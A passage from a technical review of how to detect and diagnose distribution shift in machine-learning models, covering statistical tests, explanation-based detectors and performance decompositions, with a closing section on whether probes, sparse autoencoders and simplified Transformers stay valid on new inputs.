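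A positive result from any of these tests shows that P(X) has changed, so an explanation that compares a case with the current population needs new reference data. It doesn't show whether the change is covariate shift, label shift or something else. A negative result means only that the test found no change in P(X). These tests don't examine P(Y|X), so none of them would detect the stricter criteria.

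Large samples cause the opposite problem, because the test detects shifts too small to matter. With 100 cases in each period, the KS test rejects when the gap exceeds 0.19, but with a million in each, a gap of 0.002 is enough. If the share of people with the symptom rose from 26% to 26.5%, the shift would be highly significant in a test on two million people. The symptom's attribution would fall only from 0.208 to 0.206, which no reader of the explanation would notice. The size of the change therefore matters more than the p-value, and the analyst can measure it by recomputing the explanation.

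### Could the new inputs be the old classes in new proportions?

The model's predictions allow a more specific test. Under label shift, the new inputs are a mixture of the old classes:

P_T(x) = q P_S(x|Y=1) + (1−q) P_S(x|Y=0)

The null hypothesis is that this is true for some base rate q between 0 and 1. The analyst can test it by comparing the reweighted source records with the new inputs, as Lipton and colleagues suggest, using a two-sample test. With many features, comparing the model's predicted probabilities is easier.

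A single symptom is a very weak test for label shift, since any share between 20% and 80% fits some q. Suppose doctors record a second symptom that, among both the ill and the healthy, is as common as the first and independent of it. In the source, 10% of people have both symptoms, 32% have exactly one and 58% have neither. Exactly one symptom occurs in 32% of the ill and 32% of the healthy, so label shift cannot change that share. If the walk-in clinic attracts people because of the first symptom only, the share rises to 36.8%. This rules out a pure label shift and requires no new diagnoses, though the clinic would need many more than 100 patients to detect the difference reliably.

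A positive result shows that P(X|Y) has changed, as long as the source was large enough to estimate the old classes well. It doesn't show that P(Y|X) has stayed the same. A negative result leaves both label shift and covariate shift possible. For example, new shares of 22%, 32% and 46% exactly fit an epidemic with 30% prevalence, but they also fit a clinic that people choose according to both symptoms, where prevalence would be 17.6%. Unlabelled data can rule out label shift but never covariate shift, because covariate shift is compatible with any mix of the inputs that occurred in the source.

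### How often tests without outcomes succeed

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran an influential early comparison on two image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They added noise, rotated images, removed members of one class and made other changes, and then counted how often each test detected a shift:

| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
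| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| KS tests on the model's predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

Testing the model's predictions worked best overall, even for shifts that were not label shifts. Removing images of one class, which is a label shift, was among the hardest changes to detect. The same test detected it in 7% of runs with 100 images and 40% of runs with 1,000.

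Some of the detected shifts were harmless. When the old data showed objects from one side and the new data from the other, the tests found a clear difference, but the classifier stayed just as accurate. The tests also found a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which many researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The handwritten sixes differ slightly in slant and shape (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰).

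Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of this benchmark and then tested five methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They injected known changes into the data. A fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the strong changes and raised false alarms 3.2% of the time. Feature-by-feature KS tests raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was a change. Pullu and colleagues blame the false alarms on columns that behave like identification numbers, which differed between the old and new samples because of how the samples were drawn. For the weakest changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes, neither MMD nor the other large-scale method was reliable. The table had no real outcome, so Pullu and colleagues computed one from the features. The results therefore don't show how well the tests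 would detect a change in customers' behaviour.

Other recent methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) covers neural networks that take a whole training table as input and make predictions without being retrained. The detector adjusts the network's last stage to contradict the network's original predictions on the new cases while remaining correct on a few labelled old ones. This is easier when the new cases are unlike the old, so an unusually low error on the old cases sets off the alarm. On 14 data sets, the detector matched or outperformed 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and had the best balance between detecting them and raising false alarms on harmless ones.

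The method's guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover the main comparison, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rates knowing which data had shifted. The impossibility results also apply to the detector. If only P(Y|X) changes, the new inputs look like any other batch from the source, so the detector raises an alarm no more often than it would if nothing had shifted.

### Comparing outcomes for similar inputs

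With some outcomes from the new period, we can test directly whether P(Y|X) has changed. The null hypothesis is that P_S(Y|X=x) = P_T(Y|X=x) for all inputs x that occur in both periods. In the symptom example, the hospital diagnoses a random sample of new patients and calculates what share are ill, separately for those with and without the symptom. Among those with the symptom, the share should be close to 31% after the covariate shift, 63% after the label shift and 10% under the stricter criteria. A sample of 100 diagnoses is often enough to detect differences this large.

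Exact matches become rare when there are many features. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) compares outcomes for similar inputs instead. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) describes comparisons as especially difficult when one period has many cases and the other only a few. An analyst can also match cases on the model's predicted probability, which amounts to checking calibration on new data. But different kinds of people can get the same predicted probability, and a change in their mix can worsen calibration even if P(Y|X) stays the same.

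If the matches are close enough, a positive result shows that the link has changed for at least some of the inputs compared. A change in the base rate alone would shift the log-odds by the same amount for every input, as in the epidemic. Under the stricter criteria, the log-odds fall by 1.39 for patients with the symptom and stay the same for the others, so a change in the base rate alone can't explain the difference.

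A negative result from a small sample is weak evidence of no change. Suppose the probability of illness given the symptom falls from 0.308 to 0.25, which makes the old attribution about a quarter too large. Of 100 randomly chosen patients, about 26 have the symptom, and a test on those 26 would detect the change only about 8% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 480 patients with the symptom, or about 1,900 diagnoses if the hospital chooses patients at random.

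### Does the outcome help to tell the periods apart?

The classifier that distinguishes old cases from new ones can also use outcomes. If P(Y|X) is the same in both periods, a patient's diagnosis gives no information about the period beyond what the symptoms already give. A classifier that uses both X and Y should then do no better than one that uses X alone. The card fraud study described earlier used a test of this type.

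Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, turn the idea into a set of five tests called DetectShift. They measure each change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over target cases of log(P_T/P_S), which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergences add up:

KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X) = KL(Y) + KL(X|Y)

Classifiers provide estimates for the joint distribution, for X and for Y, and subtraction gives the two conditional ones. For the running example, we can calculate the exact values:

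| Divergence | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0 |
| P(Y∣X) | 0 | 0.119 | 0.032 |
| P(Y) | 0.006 | 0.154 | 0.020 |
| P(X∣Y) | 0.029 | 0 | 0.012 |
| P(X,Y) | 0.035 | 0.154 | 0.032 |

Each pure shift gives a zero in a different row. With real data the estimates are never exactly zero, so each needs a test. For P(X), P(Y) and the joint distribution, DetectShift shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the divergence is at least as large as in the unshuffled data. For P(X|Y), it shuffles these labels only among cases with the same outcome. To test P(Y|X), it fits a model of the outcome and replaces the new outcomes with random draws from that model.

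The first four tests keep false alarms at the chosen rate, but the test of P(Y|X) does so only approximately because the fitted model is never exact. The model's errors matter more as the number of new cases grows. The hospital with 100 training patients estimated a probability of 0.385 instead of 0.308. If it treated 0.385 as exact and then diagnosed 10,000 new patients from the same population, it would almost certainly report a conditional shift that had not happened.

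Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to monthly credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020. The shift in the inputs grew from the start. From February 2020, when the outcomes began to cover the pandemic, changes in P(Y) and P(Y|X) made up more of the total shift. The researchers suspect that banks' relief measures, such as longer payment terms, caused these changes, but the tests can't confirm this.

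### Mixed shifts that affect only a few features

When the tests reject the hypotheses that P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) are unchanged, the shift is neither pure covariate shift nor pure label shift. It may still have a simple structure, as when the base rate changes in only one age group. In the example with age, suppose an outbreak raises the share of older people who are ill from 42% to 60%. An older patient with the symptom is now more likely to be ill, and a larger share of the ill are old, so both conditional distributions have changed. But among people of the same age and health, the symptom is as common as before.

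This is an example of sparse joint shift, which Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, define by the existence of a subset S of the features for which

P_S(X_rest | X_S, Y) = P_T(X_rest | X_S, Y)

Here X_S contains the features in the subset (in this case, age), and X_rest contains the others. If the subset is empty, the definition reduces to label shift. A covariate shift confined to a few features is another special case.

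The assumption makes the problem solvable again without diagnoses. After the outbreak, 56% of older people have the symptom, so the confusion-matrix calculation for that group gives (0.56 − 0.2)/0.6 = 60% ill. But if a cold had instead raised the share of healthy older people with the symptom to 39%, 56% of all older people would also have it. The calculation would again give 60%, although the true rate of illness would still be 42%.

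To find the subset, Amoukou and colleagues reweight the source to match the target on various sets of features, and choose the smallest set that brings the whole source distribution almost as close to the target as the best set does. They prove that the ideal version of this search finds the right features if the shift is sparse and has a unique smallest set, but one can't confirm those conditions by running the search on inputs alone. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for changes in both inputs and outcomes, first overall and then in detail.

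### Late and missing outcomes

Outcomes are often known too late to test whether the link has changed recently. In the Brazilian data, the outcome is whether a person falls 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months, so a lender can't fully test February's link until May. If it tests earlier and counts everyone who hasn't yet fallen behind as a good payer, the default rate will look too low, and the test will show a conditional shift even if there is none. Comparing both periods after the same length of follow-up avoids this error, unless people have started to default earlier or later than before.

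Some outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and doctors don't test everybody. This does little harm if the choice of whom to test depends only on recorded features, because P(Y|X) is then the same among tested and untested patients with the same features. But doctors also act on things that nobody records. Suppose they test 80% of the ill patients with the symptom and 40% of the healthy ones. Among those tested, 47% are ill, compared with 30.8% of all patients with the symptom. A hospital that compared this figure with an older survey of all its patients would wrongly conclude that the link between symptom and illness had changed.

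Testing a small random sample of patients removes this bias. Rabanser and colleagues suggest an easier check, obtaining outcomes for the cases that a classifier ranks as most typical of the new data. This can quickly show whether the model fails on those cases, but they are not a random sample, so the check doesn't give the model's accuracy on the whole target.

### From available data to a conclusion

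Each conclusion below covers only changes large enough for the test to detect, and conclusions about P(Y|X) apply only to inputs that occur in both periods.

| Data from the target | Result | Strongest justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | No difference in P(X) | No sign of a change in the inputs; P(Y∣X) is unknown |
| Inputs only | P(X) differs | The inputs have changed; the kind of shift is unknown |
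| Inputs and predictions | No mix of the old classes fits | Not a pure label shift |
| Inputs and predictions | Some mix of the old classes fits | Label shift is possible, but so is covariate shift |
| Random sample of outcomes | P(X) differs, P(Y∣X) does not | Consistent with covariate shift |
| Random sample of outcomes | P(Y) differs, P(X∣Y) does not | Consistent with label shift |
| Random sample of outcomes | Log-odds changed by different amounts for different inputs | Conditional shift |
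| Late outcomes | Any of the above | Applies to the period the outcomes describe, not to today |
| Outcomes for selected cases | P(Y∣X) differs | Either the link or the selection has changed |

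## Can explanations be used to detect and diagnose a shift?

A test on inputs alone can flag a shift in a feature that the model ignores. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, propose comparing attributions instead, so that the test flags only shifts that affect how the model reaches its predictions. They define explanation shift as a difference between the distributions of a fixed model's attributions on source data and on new data.

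### Telling old attributions from new ones

The detector works in four steps:

1. Train the model f on source data, but keep some source cases out of the training.
2. Compute the attributions of f for these held-out cases and for the new cases. Each case becomes a list of numbers, one per feature.
3. Train a second classifier, usually a logistic regression, on half of these lists to tell old cases from new ones.
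4. Measure its AUC (area under the curve) on the other half. This is the probability that it gives a random new case a higher "new" score than a random old one, counting ties as half.

An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no change in how the model uses its features. If the AUC is clearly higher, the classifier's coefficients indicate which attributions changed. In the symptom example, the attribution is 0.208 for patients with the symptom and −0.073 for the others. The higher value applies to 38% of patients at the walk-in clinic and 26% at the hospital, which gives an AUC of 0.56.

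The attributions for old and new cases need the same reference distribution. If the analyst used hospital patients as the reference for old cases and clinic patients for new ones, the new attributions would be 0.174 and −0.107, so a decision tree could separate every new case from every old one, with an AUC of 1. The tree could do this even without a shift if 26% of people in one reference sample had the symptom and 27% in the other.

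### Why changed predictions imply changed attributions

Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction over the reference data. If two inputs x and x′ have different predictions and the reference is fixed, the average cancels:

Σ_j φ_j(x′) − Σ_j φ_j(x) = f(x′) − f(x) ≠ 0

If a model gives two inputs different predictions, at least one attribution must differ between them, because each prediction is the sum of its attributions and a fixed average. Mougan and colleagues prove this for a pair of inputs, and it extends to whole distributions. If the distribution of attributions stays the same, the distribution of predictions does too.

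Attributions can shift even when the distribution of predictions does not. Suppose f(x) = x₁ + x₂, with x₁ uniform between 0 and 1 and x₂ uniform between 1 and 2, and suppose the two features swap ranges in the new data. The predictions keep the same distribution. But with the source means of 0.5 and 1.5 as the reference, the attribution of x₁ moves from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between 0.5 and 1.5, and that of x₂ moves down by the same amount. A detector based on attributions would separate old from new data perfectly, while a test on predictions would not detect the shift.

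The reference must also stay fixed in this example. If the analyst subtracted the new means from the new data, every attribution would again lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the explanation shift would disappear. The paper makes this mistake in an appendix example, where it raises the mean of every feature and then subtracts the new mean. It concludes that the attributions have a different distribution, but its formulas give the same distribution before and after.

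Even when the distributions differ, the second classifier may fail to detect the difference. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, considers the model f(x) = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is 0 or 1. In one group the features are always equal, and in the other they always differ. Both values are equally common for each feature in both groups, so each attribution on its own has the same distribution in both. Yet the prediction is always 0 in the first group and either 1 or −1 in the second. Mougan Navarro concludes that one has to compare the attributions jointly. But a logistic regression on both attributions, which is the usual version of the detector, would still have an AUC of 0.5, because no weighted sum of them separates the groups. It would therefore miss this change in predictions, despite the proof.

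### The simulated tests

In the main simulation, Mougan and colleagues drew 50,000 source cases with two independent, normally distributed features and 50,000 new cases in which the features had a correlation of 0.2. The outcome was X₁ × X₂ plus noise, and the model was a set of gradient-boosted trees. KS tests on the two features did not detect the shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60), but the same tests on the two attributions did (p = 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ and 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸).

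This is weaker evidence for attributions than it appears from the p-values. The input tests checked one feature at a time, so they couldn't detect a change in correlation. At this sample size, the two correlations differ by more than 30 standard errors, so almost any test on both features together would have found the change. A test on predictions would have found it too, because if the model has learned x₁x₂ exactly, each feature's attribution is half the prediction. Revealing one feature leaves the average prediction at zero, since the other feature has a mean of zero, so the two features split x₁x₂ equally. The paper's comparison of methods also lists tests on predictions as able to detect this shift.

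A second simulation compared more methods. The outcome was X₁ × X₂ + X₃, and the correlation between the first two features rose from 0 to 1. For each method, Mougan and colleagues measured how closely its score followed that rise:

| Method | Correlation of its score with the size of the shift |
|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 |
| Distance between distributions of predictions | 0.97 |
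| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 |
| KS test on inputs | 0.01 |

The classifier on inputs probably did badly because a logistic regression on raw inputs responds mainly to changes in their means, which stayed the same. The attributions contain the product x₁x₂, whose mean rises with the correlation, so a logistic regression can detect the shift from them. A more flexible classifier on the inputs might have done as well. The table doesn't show how often each method raises a false alarm.

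Attributions have a clearer advantage over inputs when the shift is irrelevant to the model. Mougan and colleagues added one standard deviation to a feature that had no effect on the outcome. The test on inputs found a difference, while the tests on predictions and attributions did not.

### A linear example that depends on the Shapley variant

The paper also gives a linear example, f(x) = a x₁ + b x₂, in which the features become correlated but their marginal distributions stay the same. It claims that the distribution of each feature's attribution changes. This is wrong for marginal Shapley values with the source distribution as the reference. The attribution of x₁ is then a(x₁ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the source mean of x₁, so its distribution depends only on that of x₁ and doesn't change.

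The claim is right for conditional values if the analyst recomputes them with the new correlation ρ. For a = b = 1 and features with mean 0 and variance 1, correcting two misprinted terms in the paper's derivation gives

φ₁ = x₁ + (ρ/2)(x₁ − x₂)

With ρ = 0.2, recomputing the conditional values raises the variance of φ₁ from 1 to 1.18. But recomputing applies different explanation functions to old and new cases, which can itself create differences. If the analyst keeps the source's conditional distributions, in which the features are independent, the conditional values equal the marginal ones and the variance of φ₁ stays at 1. The two marginal attributions do become correlated, but only because they are rescaled copies of the inputs. For a linear model, the detector is then a test on the inputs that leaves out features with a coefficient of zero.

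Mougan and colleagues tested whether the choice of Shapley variant matters in practice by comparing California in 2014 with Puerto Rico in 2018 on four census tasks. The two variants gave almost identical AUCs (0.736438 and 0.736439 for income). However, both the model and the detector were linear. With a linear model, both variants are linear functions of the inputs, so a linear detector can generally extract the same information from either. The results are therefore weak evidence about nonlinear models.

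### Results on census data

In one experiment with real data, Mougan and colleagues trained income models on White Americans, without race as a feature, and then added a growing share of Black Americans to the new data. The detector's score had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, for both a logistic regression and boosted trees. A KS test on the raw inputs reached 0.99, so the detector had no advantage at finding this shift. Comparing only the feature importance rankings did worse, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.81, because attributions can change a lot without changing rank.

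The detector is more useful for showing whether a shift affects a particular model. In a related test, trees with only one or two levels of splits showed almost no explanation shift, while deeper trees showed more. A test of the inputs alone would give the same result for all of them.

Another experiment trained models on data from California in 2014 and compared their attributions there with those for several states and Puerto Rico in 2018. California in 2018 differed least. For the income model, the journal version reports that Puerto Rico differed most, mainly because of place of birth, while the preprint, *Explanation Shift* (2023), reports that Kansas did. An alarm about Puerto Rico would have been justified, because Liu and colleagues found that a Californian income model loses a lot of accuracy there. But they attributed most of that loss to a change in P(Y|X), whereas place of birth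 is a difference in the inputs. The detector can't show why the predictions were wrong.

### Pure conditional shift

Because attributions don't depend on outcomes, the detector can't pick up a pure conditional shift. Under the stricter diagnostic criteria, the detector's true AUC is exactly 0.5, however many patients the hospital adds. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the method can't predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

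An analyst who has outcomes from the new period can train a second model on that period's data and compare its attributions with those of the first. Mougan and colleagues tried this after changing a simulated outcome from X₁²X₂ to X₁X₂². The distributions of the inputs, the outcomes and the models' predictions stayed the same, but the attributions differed. The analyst would also need a baseline comparison between two models trained on separate samples from the old period.

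### Finding the features behind a conditional shift

Lyu and colleagues use outcomes from the target to identify the features whose link to the outcome has changed. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model's output h(x) and fits a correction to it. For a yes-or-no outcome, the calculation uses log-odds:

target log-odds at x = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_d x_d

The fit minimizes the prediction error on target cases plus a penalty λ Σ|δ_j|, which sets many of the δ_j to zero. Features with a nonzero δ_j are possible sources of the shift. Under the stricter criteria, the right correction is −1.39 for patients with the symptom and zero for everyone else. The source model can have any form, but the method relies on the correction being simple and involving few features.

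If the source model already made errors on the source population, the correction mixes those errors with the shift. SGShift-A therefore fits a shared correction to both populations and attributes only the remaining correction to the shift. SGShift-K gives each feature an artificial copy, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the outcome. It selects a feature only if that feature improves the correction clearly more than its copy does. Under certain assumptions, this limits the expected share of false discoveries, but constructing valid copies requires knowing how the features are distributed.

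To test the method with known answers, Lyu and colleagues took three medical data sets, generated artificial outcomes, and changed the effect of randomly chosen features in the target. They measured how well each method ranked the changed features above the others, as an AUC:

| Method | Few features changed | Most features changed |
|---|---|---|
| SGShift-K | 0.86–0.99 | 0.82–0.95 |
| Comparing SHAP values of separately trained models | 0.76–0.82 | 0.60–0.86 |

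The basic version of SGShift was less reliable. In one setting, on COVID-19 data with many changed features, it scored 0.80 and the SHAP comparison scored 0.86. In the sample-size experiment on hospital cost data, SGShift-K found over half the changed features with 100 target cases and over 85% with 500, at a false positive rate of 5%. The simulations probably favour SGShift, because they alter outcomes on the same scale that it uses to fit its correction.

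On real data nobody knows which features changed their link to the outcome, so Lyu and colleagues measured how much of the lost performance a correction could recover. In 87 pairs of American states where an income model did worse in the target state, a correction using fewer than half the features recovered at least 90% of the lost performance. For many pairs, fewer than 5% of the features were enough. This shows that correcting for a few features can repair the predictions, but not that only those features changed, because a correlated feature can stand in for one that did.

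### Explaining a change in the average prediction

A bank may want to know why its model approves more loans than last year, long before it learns who repays. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that needs only inputs and predictions. It uses the splits of a decision tree to define subgroups. Each split has a probability, such as the share of employed applicants who earn less than $50,000, and the method divides the change in the average prediction among the changes in these probabilities.

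The division uses Shapley values, with probabilities in place of features. Take the earlier model that predicts disease from age and symptom. Suppose the share of older people rises from 20% to 70%, and the share of older people with the symptom rises from 45% to 56%. The average prediction then rises from 0.100 to 0.345. The new age mix alone would raise it to 0.300, and the higher symptom rate alone to 0.113. We can make the two changes in either order, and averaging each one's effect over both orders attributes 0.216 of the rise to the age mix and 0.029 to the symptom rate.

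For a single tree, the contributions always add up to the whole change. For a forest, ShapShift analyses each tree separately, adds a term for the change that tree leaves unexplained, and selects the tree with the smallest term. Bewley and colleagues applied this to a forest of 100 trees that classified breast tumours. The average predicted probability of malignancy was 0.253 lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for those reported that month. The best tree left 0.4% of this change unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. In the best tree, a rise in the share of tumours with low values for one feature of the cell nuclei explained most of the fall. For other kinds of model, ShapShift first fits a surrogate tree.

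An explanation may not be unique even when the unexplained term is small, because two trees that split on different correlated features could each account for nearly all of a change but explain it differently. The method also explains predictions rather than outcomes, so in the example with age, the explanation would be the same whether an outbreak of the disease or a common cold had caused the extra symptoms.

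### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

Entropic Projection Alignment, the method of Amoukou and colleagues described earlier, reweights source records to match the target. An analyst can estimate a model's performance on the target by averaging its known source errors with these weights. This requires target inputs but no target outcomes, and the shift must be sparse in the sense defined earlier.

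The age example shows how wrong the estimate can be if this assumption fails. A model that flags older people with the symptom misclassifies 20% of older people both in the source and after the outbreak, so the assumption holds and reweighting gives the right estimate. If a cold causes the extra symptoms instead, the inputs look the same and the estimate is still 20%, but the model misclassifies 31% of older people.

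*Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) addresses the complaint that monitoring tools don't explain why a model's performance degraded. Bewley and colleagues describe its method, explanatory performance estimation, as matching the source distribution to the target with optimal transport, which pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible. The method then estimates the resulting change in performance and divides it among the features much as SHAP does. This should separate a harmful shift in one feature from a larger but harmless shift in another.

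Matching inputs doesn't determine outcomes, so any such estimate needs an assumption about them. One such assumption is that each case keeps its outcome when its inputs change. To match the hospital's patients to the walk-in clinic's, optimal transport would move 120 of every 1,000 from "no symptom" to "symptom". If those 120 kept their outcomes, nearly all of them would be healthy, and a model that flags everyone with the symptom would have an error rate of 31%. This estimate is right if a faulty test has begun to report symptoms that people don't have. The actual error rate is 28% at the clinic and 20% in the epidemic, where the inputs look the same as the clinic's.

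### Splitting a loss of performance into two parts

With target outcomes, an analyst can measure the loss directly and estimate how much of it comes from P(X) and how much from P(Y|X). *Diagnosing Model Performance under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposed a way to do this, and Liu and colleagues built on it to obtain the shares reported earlier.

Let R_S(x) and R_T(x) be the model's expected error at input x in the source and the target, and let M be a mix of inputs that are reasonably common in both. The change in error is the sum of three terms:

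E_T[R_T] − E_S[R_S] = (E_M[R_S] − E_S[R_S]) + E_M[R_T − R_S] + (E_T[R_T] − E_M[R_T])

The first and last terms change the inputs while keeping the link fixed, so they are attributed to a change in P(X). The middle term compares the two links on the same inputs, so it is attributed to a change in P(Y|X). The split depends on the choice of M and doesn't cover inputs that occur in only one population. Unlike SGShift, it doesn't identify which features are responsible. Lyu and colleagues also describe it as attributing to P(Y|X) any change that covariate shift doesn't explain.

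The table shows several of these methods applied to the three shifts in the symptom example. The last two rows use the model that flags everyone with the symptom. M is a mix halfway between source and target.

| Quantity | Needs target outcomes | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the explanation shift detector | No | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Change in average prediction | No | +0.034 | +0.034 | 0 |
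| Correction to the log-odds | Yes | None | +1.35 for everyone | −1.39 with the symptom |
| Change in error due to P(X), points | Yes | +8.0 | +5.6 | 0 |
| Change in error due to P(Y∣X), points | Yes | 0 | −5.6 | +5.4 |

In the epidemic, the total error stays at 20% because the two parts cancel, so the total alone doesn't reveal the shift. The decomposition also assigns part of a pure label shift to P(Y|X), so a large share for P(Y|X) is not enough to diagnose a conditional shift. The correction to the log-odds distinguishes label shift from conditional shift.

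### Is it circular to judge a shift by explanations?

An attribution computed with source data may be misleading for the target population, so using it to detect whether the population has changed looks circular.

Attributions can help detect a shift in P(X) even if they describe the new population poorly, because detection only requires applying the same function to old and new inputs. If P(X) has not changed, any fixed function of X has the same distribution in both periods. A real difference in attributions is therefore evidence of a real difference in inputs. This holds only if the model, reference data and estimation settings are the same for both periods. If an analyst updates the reference data between them, the attributions can differ even when P(X) has not changed.

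A "no change" result is harder to interpret, because attributions discard information. Suppose again that height is no longer correlated with weight among life jacket customers. Model A uses only height, so its attributions have the same distribution as before. The model does behave as it did before, but this doesn't show that its recommendations suit tall, light people, who never appeared in the training data. A joint test on height and weight would detect these new customers.

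The objection is strongest when the analyst uses the detector to identify the features responsible for the shift. The detector is a second model, trained on a mixture of old and new cases, and its coefficients explain that model. They depend on the mixture and on how the first model behaves on unrealistic inputs. In the simulation with the outcome X₁ × X₂, the attributions for both features changed although neither feature's own distribution did. If the features were readings from two sensors, an engineer who concluded that both sensors had drifted would find nothing wrong with either, because only the relation between their readings had changed.

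## Do explanations of a neural network's internal workings hold on new inputs?

Attributions, surrogates and counterfactuals relate a model's outputs to its inputs. Researchers who study neural networks can also look at what happens in between. As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and researchers try to work out what these numbers stand for or what they do. Three tools are common:

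- A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the activations, such as whether a film review is positive.
- A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. To find one, they switch components off or replace their activations and measure how the output changes.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call the entries features and try to give each one a meaning, such as "text in French".

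All three rely on activations recorded on some set of inputs, so a researcher who studies the same network with a different set may reach a different explanation.

### Prompts, behaviours and contexts

For a language model, the input X is a prompt. The outcome Y is either something the model does, such as refusing a request, or a concept that people label in the text, such as whether a statement is true. The context is the task, the users and the surrounding text.

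If developers study a model on English prompts but its users write in Swahili, the change in inputs may be a covariate shift. If annotators adopt a new definition of "harmful", the link between prompts and labels changes, which is a conditional shift. Label shift is common because researchers often train probes on balanced classes. If such a probe gives a prompt a 95% probability of being harmful, but only one real request in 1,000 is harmful, correcting for the base rate lowers that probability to 1.9%.

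These categories of shift fit neural networks only loosely. If Y is the model's own behaviour, P(Y|X) can't change while the weights and sampling settings stay the same. But a probe estimates P(Y|H), where H is the activations at some layer. If H leaves out something about the prompt that affects the behaviour, a new mix of prompts can change P(Y|H), just as leaving age out of the disease model turned a covariate shift into a label shift. Context also partly overlaps with X, since earlier messages are part of the prompt but the user's intentions are not. Because long prompts rarely recur, analysts can't estimate importance weights by counting, or easily tell whether the source data contained anything like a new prompt.

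### The texts behind a label

To interpret a neuron or an SAE feature, researchers often collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. If a(x) is the activation on text x and t is a threshold, the texts above the threshold have the distribution

P(x | a(X) ≥ t) = P(x) / P(a(X) ≥ t)

A label based on the texts that most activate a neuron depends on P(x), the distribution of texts in the corpus. Suppose a neuron's activation exceeds a chosen threshold on 10% of recipes, 10% of court judgments and nothing else. In a corpus with 99 recipes for every judgment, 99% of the texts above the threshold are recipes, so the neuron seems to detect cooking. In a law library, the same neuron seems to detect legal language. Checking either label on more texts from the same corpus would appear to confirm it.

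*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) credits Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) with showing that individual neurons in the language model BERT can appear to encode a concept when they don't. One possible cause is the choice of corpus.

Probes have a similar problem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that honesty and formality may be indistinguishable if they occur together in the examples used for labelling. Suppose a network represents both, and in the training examples every honest answer is formal and every dishonest one informal. A probe that detects formality will then classify honesty with 100% accuracy on those examples. If all honest answers in new data are still formal but half the dishonest ones are too, and the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy falls to 75%. The life jacket models that used height and weight had the same ambiguity,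 but here the ambiguity is in the probe, and the network may be working well.

An SAE depends on its training text in another way. Training minimizes the average error in reconstructing the activations a, plus a penalty for using many dictionary entries:

E[ ‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁ ]

Here φ turns activations into dictionary entries, ψ turns them back, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The expectation is over the training text, so a dictionary with limited room favours concepts that are common there. Suppose the penalty is negligible and the dictionary has room for only one of two unrelated concepts that never occur together. Concept A occurs in 10% of texts with strength 1, and concept B in 1% of texts with strength 2. Leaving out A would give an average squared error of 0.10 × 1² = 0.10, and leaving out B only 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, so training leaves out B. If B occurs in 10% of new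 texts, the error from leaving it out rises to 0.40.

Joshi and colleagues cite *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that probes built on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features fail under distribution shift. They take this as a reason to improve how researchers train and evaluate SAEs, not to discard them. Such a failure counts against SAEs in particular only if a probe on the raw activations does better under the same shift.

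### Simplified Transformers that diverge on new inputs

Researchers often simplify activations before interpreting them, for example by plotting them in two or three dimensions. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs. The networks were Transformers, the type behind most current language models. A Transformer's attention heads compare two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, to determine which earlier positions in a text each position draws on.

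Friedman and colleagues trained small Transformers with two attention heads on 200,000 strings of matched brackets. The strings had 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting, and the task was to predict the closing bracket. The trained models were perfect on new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, and nearly perfect on unfamiliar patterns. When the nesting was deeper than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

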